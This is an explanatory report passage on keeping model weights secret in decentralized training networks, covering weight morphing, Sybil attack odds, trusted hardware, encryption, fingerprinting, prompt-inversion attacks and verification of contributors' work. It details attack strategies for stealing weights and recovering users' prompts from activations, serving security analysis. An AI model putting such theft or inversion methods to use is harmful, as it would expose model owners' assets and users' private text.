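Long and colleagues estimate that morphing every 30 seconds while running a finished model adds 3% to latency (the time a request takes), 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to the GPU memory needed. These figures are for Llama 3.2-1B (width 2,048) processing four sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time. They report that morphing every 100 updates during training adds 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to the memory. These percentages are lower because the backward pass already takes so much time and memory.

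The 3% is hard to account for. One morphing step took about 0.05 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 chip, and generating the random matrix in 64-bit arithmetic took 95% of that. But 0.05 seconds out of every 30 is only 0.17%, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. The 0.05 seconds may be the time for a single layer. Llama 3.2-1B has 16 layers, so one machine working through them in turn would need 0.8 seconds, or 2.7% of each 30-second interval. In a real pipeline, the stages could do this work at the same time.

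The estimate may also leave out some of the work between morphing steps. The four additional matrices increase each layer's storage by about 20%, or about 1 GB for the whole model. The node also has to multiply every token's activations by these matrices. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight, so the arithmetic in each layer should rise by a similar percentage. A network that used only rotations could halve both increases by dropping the two normalisation matrices, because rotations don't change the size of a list.

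Transforms would make up a much larger share of the traffic on slow connections. One transform for Llama 3.2-1B has 4.2 million entries, half as many as the activations for one batch. For it to be only 0.1% of the traffic, the stages must exchange about 500 batches every 30 seconds. At 32 bits per number, that requires a 4.5 Gbps link. At the home upload speed of 60 Mbps, sending the transform takes 2.2 seconds, or 7% of each 30-second interval. For a model as wide as Pluralis-8B (5,120), it takes 14 seconds.

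A simple way around this would be for the lower stage to send the short random seed from which it generated T, so that the upper stage could generate the same matrix. This would require extra computation but almost no bandwidth.

### From one machine to a real network

Long and colleagues acknowledge that they ran all these tests as simulations on a single machine. The stages never exchanged transforms over the internet, and no participant dropped out during a morphing step.

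Timing would matter a great deal in a real network. If the lower stage switches to its new weights and the upper stage misses the message, every token that passes through comes out wrong, like the (−6, 1) in the first table. The replicas of a stage can average their weights only if they use the same transforms, so they also have to switch together. A typical middle stage of Pluralis-8B had about 15 nodes, and according to Avraham and colleagues there was often at least one node in the run that completely failed to average its weights with the others. The UPM paper describes how two neighbouring stages exchange a transform, but not how to coordinate groups like these.

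Morphing also makes it harder for new nodes to join. In Pluralis-8B, a contributor's node started from a saved copy of its stage, which could be hundreds of updates old. Over the next 400 updates, it replaced the old weights with averages from the other replicas, a small part at a time. If the stage had morphed since the copy was saved, the old and new weights would be incompatible. The network could give the new node the transforms it had missed, but their product is a bridge matrix, which the network must keep from attackers. It would be safer for the node to download the current weights from a working replica, but Pluralis avoided this for contributors to reduce traffic on its own nodes.

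How often to morph would also need some thought, because an update in Pluralis-8B took nearly a minute on average. Morphing every 100 updates, as in the estimate of training costs, would mean one step every hour and a half, and newcomers would have to wait more than three hours. Morphing every 30 seconds would keep the wait short, but the stages would change their weights about twice during each update and would also have to transform the gradients they had collected so far.

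Saved copies are also a risk, because morphing does not protect a set of stages saved at the same moment. A company that kept copies of every stage, as Pluralis did, could still assemble a UPM.

The method also assumes that the network can authenticate its nodes and check that they return valid activations. For Pluralis-8B, a central service handled authentication by issuing signed credentials to every node it admitted. But the future work listed in Pluralis' *Overview* of its training system includes defences against participants who try to disrupt training.

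Compression between stages may be the most serious problem. Long and colleagues did not test morphing with it, and the two methods appear to conflict. To compress activations, nodes subtract each token's starting list of numbers, which they look up in a shared table. After morphing, the activations at a boundary have been changed by every transform applied there so far, so the nodes on either side would need a version of the table changed in the same way.

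Anyone with both the original table and the transformed one could solve for the combined transform and remove it from the stage's weights. Doing this at each stage would make copies taken at different times fit together again. Keeping the original table secret would not help for long, because two transformed versions from different times would reveal the bridge matrix between them. The nodes could send their activations uncompressed, but this would take about 100 times as much bandwidth.

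## How hard an unextractable model is to steal

A participant can try to steal the whole model without breaking into anyone's computer. They join the network, copy the stage they are given, leave, and rejoin under a new name, hoping for a different stage. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants. In an ordinary pipeline, a patient attacker will eventually collect every stage. Unextractable Protocol Models are meant to prevent this by making stages copied at different times incompatible.

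### The odds of collecting every stage

Long and colleagues estimate the attacker's chances from four numbers:

- p is the attacker's share of all the nodes available to the network.
- R is the number of replicas of each stage.
- S is the number of stages.
- T is the number of morphing steps during which the attacker keeps trying.

If the network fills every place in the pipeline at random at each step, each place goes to the attacker with probability p. The attacker misses all R places in a stage with probability (1 − p)^R, and so gets at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R, which is roughly pR when p is small.

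Without morphing, the attacker can collect the stages at any time. Over T steps, the chance of getting a particular stage is roughly pRT, so the chance of getting all of them is:

chance without protection ≈ (pRT)^S

This shortcut works only while pRT is well below 1. For larger values, the full expression is [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S. For a model with 16 stages and 10 replicas of each, an attacker who has one node in every thousand has a 90% chance of holding every stage within 500 steps. At 30 seconds per step, that is just over four hours.

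With morphing, the copies must all come from within three consecutive steps, so that the attacker can use the transforms they received to convert every copy to the middle step. The chance of getting a particular stage within three steps is roughly 3pR, and T steps contain T − 2 such windows:

chance with full incompatibility ≈ (T − 2) × (3pR)^S

Trying for twice as long now only doubles the attacker's chance of success, whereas without protection it could multiply the chance by up to 2^16, or about 65,000. For the attacker with one node in a thousand, 3pR is 0.03, and 0.03^16 is about 4 in 10^25. After a million steps, which take 347 days, the chance is still only about 4 in 10^19.

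Now give the attacker 2% of the nodes. The shortcut gives 282, which can't be a probability, so this case needs the full formula:

1 − (1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S)^(T − 2)

The chance of getting a particular stage within three steps is 1 − 0.98^30, or 0.455. The chance of getting all 16 is 0.455^16, about 3.3 in a million. Over a million steps, the attacker has a 96% chance of success, reaching a 50% chance after 73 days.

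| Attacker's share of the nodes | Chance of a complete set in 347 days |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | less than 1 in 10^18 |
| 0.5% | about 2 in 100 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 2,250 |
| 2% | 96% |
| 3% | practically certain |

These odds apply to transformers, which have full incompatibility. In a network without skip connections, even the attacker with 0.1% of the nodes would have a 90% chance of success within about two days.

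The table also counts only complete sets of stages. An attacker with 1% of the nodes has a 36% chance of getting at least 14 of the 16 stages within some three-step window, and could then train replacements for any missing stages. Long and colleagues discuss this kind of partial theft for unprotected models, but don't measure how much compute the replacements would take.

### Counting nodes instead of percentages

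How hard the model is to steal depends on how many places the attacker holds compared with the number of stages. In the example, the model has 160 places, so an attacker with a 2% share holds about three at a time. Recruiting more contributors to run extra replicas doesn't make theft harder. If the network doubles the number of nodes and the number of replicas, the attacker's share halves but each stage has twice as many places, so pR stays the same.

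Long and colleagues suggest keeping 3pR below about 0.2, which means an attacker holds, on average, no more than one place for every 15 stages. They expect p to be between 0.001% and 1%, and R between 3 and 100. At the top of both ranges, an attacker would hold 16 places in a 16-stage model and would probably have a complete set within minutes.

The formula is also unreliable for attackers with very few nodes, because it treats every place as a separate draw. One node can visit at most three stages in three steps, so an attacker with a single node could never collect 16 stages in time.

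Random reassignment at every step would also be impractical, because a node has to download new weights whenever it changes stage. In the Pluralis-8B run, contributors' nodes needed 500 updates, or about eight hours, to catch up after joining. Long and colleagues recommend that a node keep its stage once it has one. Newcomers would still face the two-step wait, and the network would give priority to those who had waited longest.

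These rules stop a node from holding two stages within the same three steps. Long and colleagues argue that an attacker would therefore have to move all their nodes at once and hope they landed in the right places. But an attacker with enough nodes could leave most in place and rejoin only with those assigned a stage it already held. If the network assigns stages at random, a party with 16 nodes would need 54 placements on average to hold all 16 stages at once. It could then save a complete, matching set despite morphing.

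Queues would slow this down, but the nodes already in place can wait. At $2 per GPU-hour, 16 nodes with one GPU each cost $768 a day, or about $23,000 a month. Training cost $20 million in the invented example, so a month of this would put the excludability ratio near 0.001. The attacker might need fewer than 16 nodes, because a node that keeps its stage receives every transform at both of its boundaries, and these could help match up copies of the neighbouring stages taken at different times. The formula doesn't account for this possibility.

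The protection therefore depends on stopping any one party from running about as many nodes as there are stages. Long and colleagues assume that no party could run that many, arguing that no single participant could afford enough hardware for a very large model. This is plausible if every stage needs an expensive server, but much less so if a gaming card is enough.

Pluralis-8B, for example, had about 100 nodes at a time, so a single node was already about 1% of the network. The outside participants ran almost two nodes each on average, and five well-placed nodes would have been enough to hold every stage open to them.

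The network also assigned nodes to stages by need rather than at random. This kept a similar number of nodes on each stage, but it would also tend to spread one party's nodes across different stages. It also makes assignments easier to predict, because a stage that has just lost several nodes is likely to receive the next nodes to join.

The central service that issued credentials, which Avraham and colleagues call the Authorizer, made a Sybil attack harder by limiting how quickly nodes could join and barring identities that misbehaved. But it couldn't easily tell whether the same person was behind several accounts. Long and colleagues also hoped to avoid this kind of central service, because they expect central authentication to be too restrictive or too costly for a large network.

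### Repairing stages that don't match

An attacker who has collected all the stages at different times could try to train the mismatched set until the stages work together again. The network can't detect this, because it happens on the attacker's own machines. The attack is a serious threat only if it takes much less computing than training a new model.

Long and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.2-1B, using both Meta's published weights and a set they had trained themselves on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They treated each of the 16 layers as a separate stage, applied mismatched transforms to the two sides of every boundary, and reassembled the layers. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as one with random weights. They then trained it on FineWeb and compared its progress with that of a new model.

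The stitched model needed at least 60% of the computing that the new model needed to reach a perplexity of 20, slightly worse than the roughly 19 of Meta's original. It needed about 80% as much as the new model to reach 17. The old weights evidently gave the attacker a head start, but it saved a smaller share of the computing when the target was harder. Transforms that stretched the weights as well as rotating them removed most of the remaining advantage at a perplexity of 17.

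An excludability ratio of 0.6 is well above the 0.1 that Long and colleagues consider sufficient, but below the ratio close to 1 that Long demanded in 2024. In the invented example, the attacker would pay $12 million to steal the model instead of $20 million to train one. Anyone with $12 million could probably find the other $8 million and train a model legitimately, since the code and data can be public.

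However, the test may have been unusually hard on the attacker. Every layer was its own stage, so the model had 15 mismatched boundaries and no two neighbouring layers that still worked together. Pluralis-8B had 32 layers in seven stages, so it had only six boundaries, and each stage kept four to six consecutive layers intact. An attacker who stitched together a model like that would start with much more of the original intact.

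The paper's appendix also suggests that more of the old model survives when fewer boundaries are mismatched. Long and colleagues found that models with many mismatches did best at a learning rate close to the one for training from scratch, while the best rate for models with only a few was closer to the much lower one for fine-tuning. They show results only for models with many mismatches, so the ratio for a pipeline with large stages could be well below 0.6.

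The attacker also might not need to retrain everything, because only a single conversion matrix is missing at each boundary. In a model as wide as Pluralis-8B, six of these matrices would have about 157 million entries in total, less than 2% of the number of weights. Long and colleagues report no test in which the attacker keeps the stolen weights fixed and learns only the conversions.

Designers could defend against both problems by using more, smaller stages, which would also make a Sybil attack more expensive. The network would be slower, though, because every extra boundary between stages adds another trip across the internet.

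The length of training could matter too. The comparison model reached a perplexity of 17 after 20 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per weight, while Pluralis-8B trained on 58 tokens per weight. If repairing a model takes a fairly fixed amount of text, the ratio will be lower for models that trained for longer. A score on web text also doesn't measure other skills, such as mathematics or coding, which the repaired model may not have recovered.

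### Working out the missing transforms

A more dangerous attack would avoid retraining. Nodes see their own weights and the activations that pass through their boundaries. If the same text went through a finished model before and after a series of morphing steps, the two sets of activations at a boundary would differ only by the combined transform. An attacker with enough pairs of matching activations could calculate that transform. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this would bring the excludability ratio close to zero.

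They consider the attack impractical because the network sends text from a huge collection along random routes, so the same input is very unlikely to reach the right places twice. During training, the weights also change between the two occasions, which itself changes the activations. These arguments are weaker once the model is finished, because its weights no longer change and its customers choose the text.

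An attacker could also try to create a match by sending false activations. To prevent this, Long and colleagues propose comparing each node's output with the stage's earlier output and with the other replicas' outputs. The network would expel any node whose output looked wrong.

Keeping the weights secret therefore depends partly on catching false work, which Pluralis has left for the future.

### Untested assumptions

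Besides the lack of tests on a real network, Long and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes or what it leaves in a computer's memory cache. Contributors fully control their own machines, so they can take such measurements for as long as they like.

The method needs far more than an honest majority. In the 16-stage example, an attacker would probably succeed within a year even if 98% of the nodes were honest. The attacker could also be a group of contributors who pool their copies, each of whom would look like an ordinary participant with one or two nodes. They would have a motive, since a complete copy might be worth more to them than their shares in the network.

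An attacker could also try statistical alignment, which compares the overall patterns in large numbers of activations instead of looking for the same activations at two different times. Rotation changes the direction of these patterns but preserves much of their shape, so an attacker might be able to use them to work out how the stages fit together. The paper tests retraining and analyses attacks that use matching activations, but it doesn't cover statistical alignment.

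All the results above come from the people who designed the method. Conference reviewers have assessed Long and colleagues' argument, but that is a much weaker test than having skilled attackers try to steal a valuable model from a working network.

### Copying the answers instead of the weights

A competitor can also train another model to imitate the network's answers, a technique called distillation. This doesn't require the weights, only an account and some money. Morphing can't interfere with distillation, because it is designed to leave the model's answers unchanged.

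Companies that keep their weights on their own servers already have this problem. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax collected over 13 million of these. When Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

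A larger campaign soon followed. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day. The figures for both campaigns come from Anthropic.

Banning accounts doesn't achieve much, because resellers quickly replace them. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. Uren describes a grey market that supplies foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents. If those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the identity checks in person.

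This is also a problem for any network that relies on identity checks to stop Sybil attacks. A contributor needs real hardware as well as an account, but hardware is easy to rent.

By a rough calculation, distillation could reduce the excludability ratio to about 0.06. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total of 57.6 billion tokens would cost about $115,000 at the invented network's price of $2 per million. The attacker would then train a free open-weight model of the same size on those tokens. If the original model had trained on a trillion tokens, this would take about 6% as much computing, which gives the ratio of 0.06. The ratio depends on the working attack that needs the least computing, so it would be 0.06 however well the network hid its weights.

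This assumes that the imitation is good enough to count as equivalent, which is far from certain. The companies that Anthropic accused already had strong models and concentrated on particular skills, such as coding and using software tools. Anthropic says that distillation costs "a fraction" of independent development but doesn't say how large. But a competitor may not need an equivalent model, because one that is almost as good and much cheaper could still take most of the network's customers.

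Distillation hasn't stopped companies from making money by selling access to their models. They can release better models before imitators catch up, and they can look for suspicious patterns across all their traffic. Anthropic also shares technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. Detecting and blocking distillation would be harder in a contributor network, since no single party would see all the requests, and hosts who earn money from every customer would have little reason to turn any away.

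Some imitators wouldn't have to pay for the model's outputs. A node that hosts the top stage calculates the probability of every possible next token for each request it handles. The node's owner could save these probabilities, which are more useful than the finished text for training an imitation, while being paid to run the model.

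## Other ways to share a model and keep its weights secret

Unextractable Protocol Models split the weights among contributors and keep changing the pieces. A network could instead keep the whole model inside hardware whose owner can't read its contents, or compute on encrypted numbers. A third proposal is to give people the model and fine those who use it without paying.

### Hardware that its owner cannot read

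A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents stay hidden from the person running the machine. On an AI server, the main processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine with keys that the host system never receives. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs extend this protection by encrypting the data they exchange with the processor. The weights are unencrypted inside GPU memory because the chip has to compute on them, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains. Access controls have to protect the weights while they are in that memory.

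Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how such a machine proves that it is genuine. A contributor network could use the same checks to hand out a model:

1. The network sends the node the weights in encrypted form.
2. The node starts the network's software inside the sealed environment.
3. The processor and the GPU each sign a report on their identity and the software they are running. The GPU's signature depends on a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory.
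4. A verification service compares the reports with the expected values, a step known as remote attestation.
5. If everything matches, the network sends the decryption key into the sealed environment, where the contributor can't get at it.

If every node used sealed hardware, each could hold the complete model without its owner being able to copy it. The network could then use DiLoCo, whose nodes train independently for long stretches, and avoid the delays of a pipeline. But the service that issues the decryption key would also need sealed hardware, or its operator could decrypt the model.

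The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same eight-GPU B200 server with the protection on and off. Well-configured language models lost 1–3% of their throughput, while some standard set-ups lost 30–40%. The arithmetic runs at full speed, but each instruction sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, sending 181 separate instructions per step made the model 2.4 times slower, and bundling them reduced the slowdown to 4%.

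Other measurements of running a model vary more. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports losses of 1–7.5% for a model with 397 billion weights on the newer B300. On the older H100, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues measured losses of 4–8% in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), but *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5–20.2% when many requests arrived at once.

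Training on eight B200s took 10–13% longer in Asad and Grunseid's tests, or 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. The whole slowdown came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. They didn't test training across several servers, but encryption is unlikely to be the bottleneck when training over the internet, because the encrypted path between processor and GPU carries about 10 GB per second, more than a thousand times as much as a 60 Mbps home upload.

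#### Trusting the chip makers and the owner's hands

The contributors no longer have to trust one another with the weights, but they have to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. It is hard to check whether that trust is justified, because most of NVIDIA's design is closed. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct it from patents and intercepted messages. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed the system was secure.

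Researchers have found weaknesses in systems like these. Some are software flaws in the sealed virtual machine, which updates can often fix. Others allow attacks through side channels or on the hardware itself. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can cheaply defeat attestation. Intel and AMD consider this attack outside the protection they offer.

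This limit is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where the people who want the secrets can't touch the machines. In a contributor network, a contributor who might want to steal the model has the server at home or in the office.

Adding contributors makes the weights harder to keep secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain network on such hardware, distinguishes between correct results and secrecy. If many operators run the same job, one honest operator is enough to catch a wrong answer. But every operator who holds a secret could leak it. If all 100 nodes hold the full model, compromising one node exposes the weights, and the excludability ratio falls to nearly zero.

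Some networks now try to verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, or admit only approved processors. This reduces the risk, but it gives someone control over who can join. The network could also combine sealed hardware with morphing. Breaking into one node would then expose only that node's stage, and the approved software would delete old transforms. Without sealed hardware, a UPM relies on each contributor to delete them.

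Home users can't take part in this. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and a server version of the RTX Pro 6000, along with certain Intel and AMD server processors, but no gaming cards. The DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop AI computer, also lacks confidential computing, according to a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. Covenant's participants, who use B200s, might qualify, but Node0's contributors with 16 GB consumer cards would not.

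### Computing on numbers nobody can read

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip maker. One method, secret sharing, splits each number into random-looking pieces. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the pieces add up to the original number.

Suppose a weight of 7 is split into two pieces, with one party holding 12 and another holding −5. To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, each party multiplies its own piece by 3, giving 36 and −15. These add up to 21, the right answer, and neither party has seen the 7. Real systems draw the pieces from a huge range, so that one piece reveals nothing. After the first layer, the activations are secret as well. Multiplying two secret numbers requires extra messages or material prepared in advance, and the operations between the matrix multiplications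 are harder still.

In a two-party system, the parties could reconstruct every weight by pooling their pieces. Shamir's secret sharing is a more flexible version that can be set up so that any three of five parties can recover the secret. The network then keeps working if two parties drop out, but any three who collude can reconstruct the weights.

*FuseFSS* (2026) runs language models on two servers this way, processing 128 tokens at a time with one GPU per server. Its security proof assumes that both servers follow the rules while trying to learn what they can. Its estimate for a long-distance connection assumes 400 MB per second, more than 50 times the home upload speed.

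#### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, one computer can do the whole calculation on encrypted numbers without being able to decrypt them. A toy version uses a secret key of 101 and encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of the key. For example, 3 might become 3 + 5 × 101 = 508, and 4 might become 4 + 2 × 101 = 206. Someone without the key can multiply these to get 104,648. The key's owner divides that by 101 and keeps the remainder, which is 12, the product of 3 and 4.

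This toy example would be easy to break. Secure schemes add small errors to every encrypted number, and the errors grow with each multiplication until the computer performs a computationally intensive refresh called bootstrapping. The scheme used in the recent language-model systems handles only additions and multiplications, so it has to approximate other operations.

Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times and considered it unworkable for language models. Since then, several teams have run Llama 3 8B with it:

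- *Cerium* (2025) used up to eight GPUs to process a 128-token prompt and produce the first token of the answer. The system could handle so few tokens that its developers checked it with multiple-choice questions instead of the standard benchmarks.
- *Cachemir* (2026) generated text on an A100, storing intermediate results so that it didn't have to process the entire prompt again for each new token.
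- Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran all 32 layers on a single H100, again with a 128-token input.

With *Cerium*'s settings, an encrypted block of 32,768 numbers can take up about 24 MB, roughly 360 times the 64 KB needed to store them as ordinary 16-bit numbers.

These systems also solve a different problem from the one protocol learning faces. In Fan and colleagues' system, the user encrypts the prompt, and the server, which has the weights, computes on it without decrypting it. A contributor network needs the weights encrypted too. If encryption made them 360 times larger, the 16 GB of weights in Llama 3 8B would become nearly 6 TB. Someone must also decrypt the answers, and anyone with the key could decrypt the weights. The network would have to divide the key among several parties, which brings back the risk of collusion.

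Training is much further off. Pluralis-8B was trained on 500 billion tokens, equivalent to 3.9 billion prompts of 128 tokens, and each token takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as in ordinary use. With an overhead of 10,000 times, the $20 million training run in the invented example would cost $200 billion. Even if better methods cut the overhead to 100 times, it would still cost $2 billion. Long and colleagues rejected cryptography for UPMs because they considered its costs prohibitive at this scale.

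### Letting people copy the model, then checking who pays

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) want people to be able to run a model on their own machines while its owner still gets paid. Their paper's title, *OML*, stands for "Open-access, Monetizable, and Loyal", and several of them belong to the Sentient Foundation.

In the ideal version, the user sends the owner a code derived from the input, without revealing the input. The owner returns a permission token, and the model gives good answers only with a valid token. The check would have to be so entangled with the weights that removing it ruined the model, because a user with the weights could delete an ordinary software check.

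Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible in principle if indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful form of program scrambling, exists for such models. They also prove that no scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. Such an attacker could imitate the model from its answers, much as in distillation.

The system they built, OML 1.0, is more modest. The owner trains the model to give particular responses to secret questions, which act as fingerprints. A host signs a licence, puts down a deposit and receives a fingerprinted copy. Checkers then pose as ordinary customers and ask the secret questions. If a host's model gives a fingerprint response but the host has no record of paying for that request, the host loses the deposit. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because the penalty comes after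 the unpaid use.

The deposit has to be large enough that a host would expect to lose money by cheating. If a host could gain $100,000 by not paying and had a 20% chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to exceed $500,000. This might work for a company selling access to the public. It would not deter a company that uses the model only in-house, where checkers can't query it, or an anonymous thief who never paid a deposit.

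A host might also try to remove the fingerprints by training the model further, or block the responses that reveal them. Cheng and colleagues list robustness to further training as an open problem, so owners can't assume that fingerprints will survive it. Chrapek and colleagues are sceptical of fingerprints and similar marks because they mostly detect theft after it has happened and offer no measurable guarantee of security.

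OML begins with an owner who already has a finished model, but in a contributor network that uses data-parallel training, every contributor could save a copy of the weights during training, before anyone added individual fingerprints. A fingerprint trained into the shared weights could identify the model, but not the contributor who leaked it.

### How the four approaches compare

| | UPM | Trusted hardware | Cryptography | OML 1.0 |
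|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on copying | makes it expensive | prevents it while the hardware holds | prevents it while the parties don't collude | deters unpaid use |
| Cost of running the model | estimated 3% more latency and 10% more GPU memory | usually 1–8% of speed, sometimes far more | up to 10,000 times for homomorphic encryption | negligible, according to its designers |
| Whom the owners must trust | nearly all contributors | chip makers and whoever can touch the machines | enough parties not to pool pieces or keys | checkers, and hosts with something to lose |
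| Hardware | any GPU that can hold a stage | certain data-centre GPUs and processors | powerful GPUs, and fast links for secret sharing | anything that can run the model |
| Training | short simulations | works on one eight-GPU server | impractical for large models | needs a finished model |
| Evidence | tests by its inventors on one machine | commercial products that outsiders have attacked | research systems running an 8-billion-weight model | a first version tested by its designers |

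Trusted hardware is the most practical choice for a network of servers in secure data centres. It is already on sale, it works for training, and its main weakness matters less when contributors can't physically access the machines. For a network that trains on home GPUs, UPMs are the only one of the four methods that could plausibly keep the weights secret, but no outsider has yet attacked them.

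### Secret weights do not keep prompts secret

A network can keep its weights secret and still let strangers read the text its users send, such as medical questions. Morphing, for example, protects only the weights. Trusted hardware can hide both the weights and the text. Homomorphic encryption, as the Llama systems use it, hides the text from a server that has the weights. With OML, users who run the model themselves don't have to show their text to anyone.

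In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts almost perfectly from the hidden states (internal activations) of several open-weight models. Various defences that shuffled the activations or added noise to them didn't stop the attack.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes one way to recover a prompt from its activations. Different prompts almost always produce different activations, so the attacker runs each possible first token through the layers and looks for a match, then repeats this for each later token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt takes at most 5 million attempts.

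This search requires all the layers below the point where the attacker sees the activations. For most shared models, it is fair to assume the attacker has them. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) notes that running a model across many participants' machines normally reveals its weights to them. But in a UPM, the host of a middle stage doesn't have the lower layers, so the near-perfect results don't carry over directly.

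The hosts of the bottom and top stages can read users' text without an attack. The bottom stage receives the prompt as plain tokens, as every stage would with Pluralis's compression, and the top stage produces the answers. If the bottom stage had ten replicas, each replica's host could read about a tenth of all prompts.

Middle-stage hosts might also learn from examples how to recover text from activations. A customer who runs a node could send known text and record the resulting activations. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reconstructed prompts even when the attacker had few queries and no outside text to learn from. One reconstruction, of a passage about a music video, garbled several words but kept the British director's first name and the location in London. Morphing would make old examples useless after each step, so the attacker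 would have to keep collecting new ones. Long and colleagues tested morphing only against theft of the weights, so how well it would protect prompts is unknown.

Some defences might help protect users' prompts. Thomas and colleagues propose Cascade, which divides each prompt among several nodes by token position. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) has the user's own device run the first few layers and disguise sensitive details before sending anything on, which makes the model 5.6–8.4% slower. In one test, the attacker could tell that the text was an airline review but not which flight it was about. This is a problem for a network with secret weights, because every user would need a copy of those first layers. A dishonest host in the next stage could get the same copy and use it to search for other users' prompts.

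## Paying contributors and checking their work

A network that pays people to train a model has to check that they do the work. Random numbers in the right format look like a gradient and take almost no computation to produce, but they might earn the same pay as honest work. In a hypothetical $20 million run, a contributor who faked all their work undetected would save nearly $20,000 and lose only $273 from the harm to the model.

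A contributor who cheats for pay will fake work only if it is cheap to fake and likely to pass, and will stop if the expected penalty is bigger than the saving. This cheating may do little harm to the model. Long notes that some of the calculations in a training run can be worthless without making the model less useful, and that developers often add randomness on purpose. A saboteur wants to ruin the model and, as Long points out, may not care what that costs. A saboteur's false work is designed to do damage, and sometimes a few steps are enough.

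### Why honest computers disagree

A network can check a node's work by having another node repeat it and comparing the results, but two honest nodes often get slightly different answers because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among many small processors, and different chips add the parts in different orders.

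The differences are tiny, but they rule out comparing hashes, the usual way to check whether large files match. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes completely if a single digit in the file changes.

Contributors could instead attach a mathematical proof that they had done the calculation correctly. Long explains that producing and checking such a proof would have to take much less computation than calculating the gradient itself. The proof would also have to be much smaller than the gradient, because the nodes have to send it over the same slow connections. Cryptographic proofs require far too much computation for this. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement at 10,000 times that of the original work or more. Proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes for a network with only 125 million weights.

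### Gauntlet: paying for updates that help

Gauntlet avoids the rounding problem by ignoring how a contributor calculated an update and testing whether it improves the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, built it for Templar, the part of the Bittensor network where the team later trained Covenant-72B. A round goes like this:

1. Contributors train on their own machines and upload compressed updates before a deadline.
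2. A validator (a participant who checks other people's work) picks five contributors at random. For each one, it measures the model's loss on some random text, applies a scaled-down version of the update, and measures the loss again. The score is the loss before minus the loss after.
3. The validator ranks the five and adjusts a long-term rating for each, much as chess players' ratings change after a tournament. The raw scores vary too much from round to round to use directly.
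4. The network averages the updates of the 15 contributors with the best overall scores.

Contributors can download one another's updates, so one could upload a copy of somebody else's. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor different text to train on. Training on a text should lower the loss on that text more than on random text, and the validator keeps a running tally of how often each contributor's updates do this. A copied update comes from training on someone else's text, so the copier's tally stays near zero. The validator multiplies each contributor's rating by their tally, which removes most of the copier's score.

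It also runs some checks that take less compute, such as comparing a few of the contributor's weights with its own to see whether the contributor's copy of the model is up to date. Each failure cuts the tally by a quarter.

Each contributor's pay is proportional to the square of their lead over the lowest scorer. If three contributors lead by 1, 2 and 3 points, they get 7%, 29% and 64% of the tokens. This encourages someone with ten GPUs to make one strong entry instead of ten weak ones. It therefore discourages people from posing as many participants, but it also favours those with the most hardware.

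Templar used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, the same as a comparison model trained in the ordinary way, and was within half a point of it on two other tests. Contributors could process as much text as they liked, so the team could only estimate the total, at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the comparison model. In the first half of the run, Templar's loss fell faster than the comparison model's, which suggests that some contributors did extra work to earn more.

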